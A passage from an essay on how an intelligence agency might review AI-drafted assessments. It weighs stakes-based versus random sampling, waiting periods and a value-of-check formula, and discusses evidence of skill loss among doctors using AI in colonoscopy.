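Experts who can't read every assessment could concentrate on those with the highest stakes. Breast screening provides good evidence that an organisation can concentrate its experts' time without missing more. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Many of the cancers missed at screening would have appeared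 before the next one, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common than with standard reading. An intelligence agency has no equivalent count of what it missed and may never learn which of its unread assessments were wrong.

The agency should also judge the stakes of an assessment by its subject, not its conclusion. A draft concluding that the trucks are building a road looks routine, but if it is wrong, the army will be unprepared. An adversary would benefit if analysts checked only the alarming drafts. The agency could decide in advance that a person will read, for example, every assessment of military activity near that border.

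Selecting by stakes leaves less time for random sampling. Suppose the agency chooses 15 assessments by stakes and 5 at random from the other 185, and all ten recurring errors are among the 185. The chance of examining at least one error in a day is then about 24 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if the agency chose all 20 at random. It would need ten working days instead of three to reach a 94 per cent chance.

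It should probably keep the five random readings anyway, because they show how often the system is wrong on questions nobody thought important. Over 250 working days there would be 1,250 readings. If the true error rate were 5 per cent and the analysts recognised every error, they would be enough to estimate it to within a little over 1 percentage point.

An agency could also keep a team that works without AI drafts. If three of the ten analysts did this, they could answer six questions a day from the evidence alone. The agency would then know what it would have concluded without the AI and could score both sets of answers. But fewer people would be left to review the other 194 assessments, and managers might be tempted to reassign the team whenever work piled up. The team also needs some reports that no AI system has selected, because otherwise AI would still be choosing its evidence.

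### When to wait

A waiting period doesn't give analysts more hours. If the agency held back every assessment until someone had read it, the backlog would grow by 180 a day and reach 900 after one working week. Compulsory waiting is therefore practical only for a few assessments, and useful only if someone uses the time for a second reading.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a waiting period, but its stated aim is to slow AI research, not to give people time to check a model's conclusions, so it isn't a precedent for holding back intelligence assessments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future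 models more capable. The commitment, quoted in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), describes the wait as an experiment and a "first small step". Häggström, who wants AI developers to stop rather than slow down, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

People can easily work around a mandatory wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how such waits would affect the arrival of superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend heavily on the forecasting model. But a commander who can't have one system's assessment until tomorrow may likewise use another system's today.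 An agency should therefore attach the wait to the action, for example by requiring an independent assessment before anyone boards a ship.

Decision-makers may have good reasons not to wait. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that when people set the pace, an assessment may no longer be relevant by the time anyone can carry out the decision based on it. They would have machines observe events, help interpret them and carry out orders within limits that people set. Because they consider it unacceptable to lose human accountability for the use of force, they would have people supervise throughout and make the decision.

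This is a serious argument for speed, although it includes no data on how often late assessments cause harm. Its weakness is in interpretation, the step between observing and deciding. If the machine has already interpreted the trucks as an attack, a human commander can still approve or refuse a strike without having any competing analysis to consider.

Whether to wait depends on the particular case. If a check never overturns a correct assessment, then:

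Value of a check = chance the AI is wrong × chance the check catches the error × loss it would prevent

Suppose the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, analysts catch half of its errors, and acting on a false report causes a loss of 1,000 units. A check then prevents an average loss of 25 units. If a suspicious ship will be at sea for another week, a four-hour delay probably loses much less than that. If missiles may be launched within the hour, the same delay could lose far more. Often the officer can take a minor precaution at once while an analyst finishes the check.

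War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* rightly argues that the principles of critical and creative thinking apply in any setting. It calls some soldiers' belief that careful analytic methods don't suit fast operations at all a misconception. But a junior intelligence officer doesn't have four spare hours to apply these methods, so a quick written estimate is more realistic.

### Do people lose the skill?

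Constant speed may also do gradual harm. *Judgment Under Tempo*, a September 2026 essay in the CIA's journal by Edmondson, a senior analyst in naval intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain over time. Nobody intends this effect, and it rarely leads to an immediate error, so if Edmondson is right, an agency that watches only its error rate may not notice the problem for years.

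Martin points out in the same issue of the journal that policymakers already delegate interpretation to analysts. An analyst who leaves that work to an AI system delegates it again, and can take it back only while still able to do it.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres started using AI to highlight possible growths. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage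 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, and busier doctors may find less. The fall was also larger at centres that started with higher rates. Unusually high rates are often partly luck and tend to drop back anyway, though the researchers took the larger fall as a sign that even highly skilled people are vulnerable. They concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

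A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
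|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors may also never have lost any skill, and the trial can't settle this because it didn't test them without AI during the middle period. A modest loss could also have gone undetected. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The less experienced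 doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI.

Other studies also give some reason for optimism. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors whose first training included AI later had better results, though they studied only six people. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI stayed steady after an AI tool was introduced, but ordinary learning could again have offset a loss of skill.

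Analysts may lose more skill than these doctors. The AI drew a box around a possible growth, but the doctor still moved the camera, looked at the bowel and decided what to do. An analyst who receives a finished draft can skip both the search for evidence and the reasoning. None of the colonoscopy studies measured the ability to think of another explanation, which is the skill a competing analysis needs most.

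### Practising without AI

An agency that already assigns people to independent readings doesn't need separate time for practice, because each reading is practice. But it needs to rotate the work among its analysts. If ten of its 50 analysts do independent readings each day, rotation would give everyone one day in five without AI drafts. A permanent team of ten would get more practice, but the other 40 would get none.

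Working without AI one day in five may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors continued to do some examinations without AI, but their detection rate in those examinations still fell. After a longer period without AI, the Norwegian doctors performed as well as before. This is a slight reason to prefer blocks of several weeks to single days, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to support a stronger conclusion.

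The practice should include the parts of the job that an AI draft makes easy to skip, such as thinking of other explanations and judging how far to trust each source. New analysts probably need this practice most, since they may never have learned these skills.

To know whether any of this works, agencies have to test people without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends directly measuring clinicians' performance with and without assistance, and an agency could do the same for its analysts. Every six months, it could give them a few disguised past cases to analyze without AI, and record their accuracy and the number of explanations they considered. The first test should come before AI drafting becomes routine, so that the agency has a baseline for later results.
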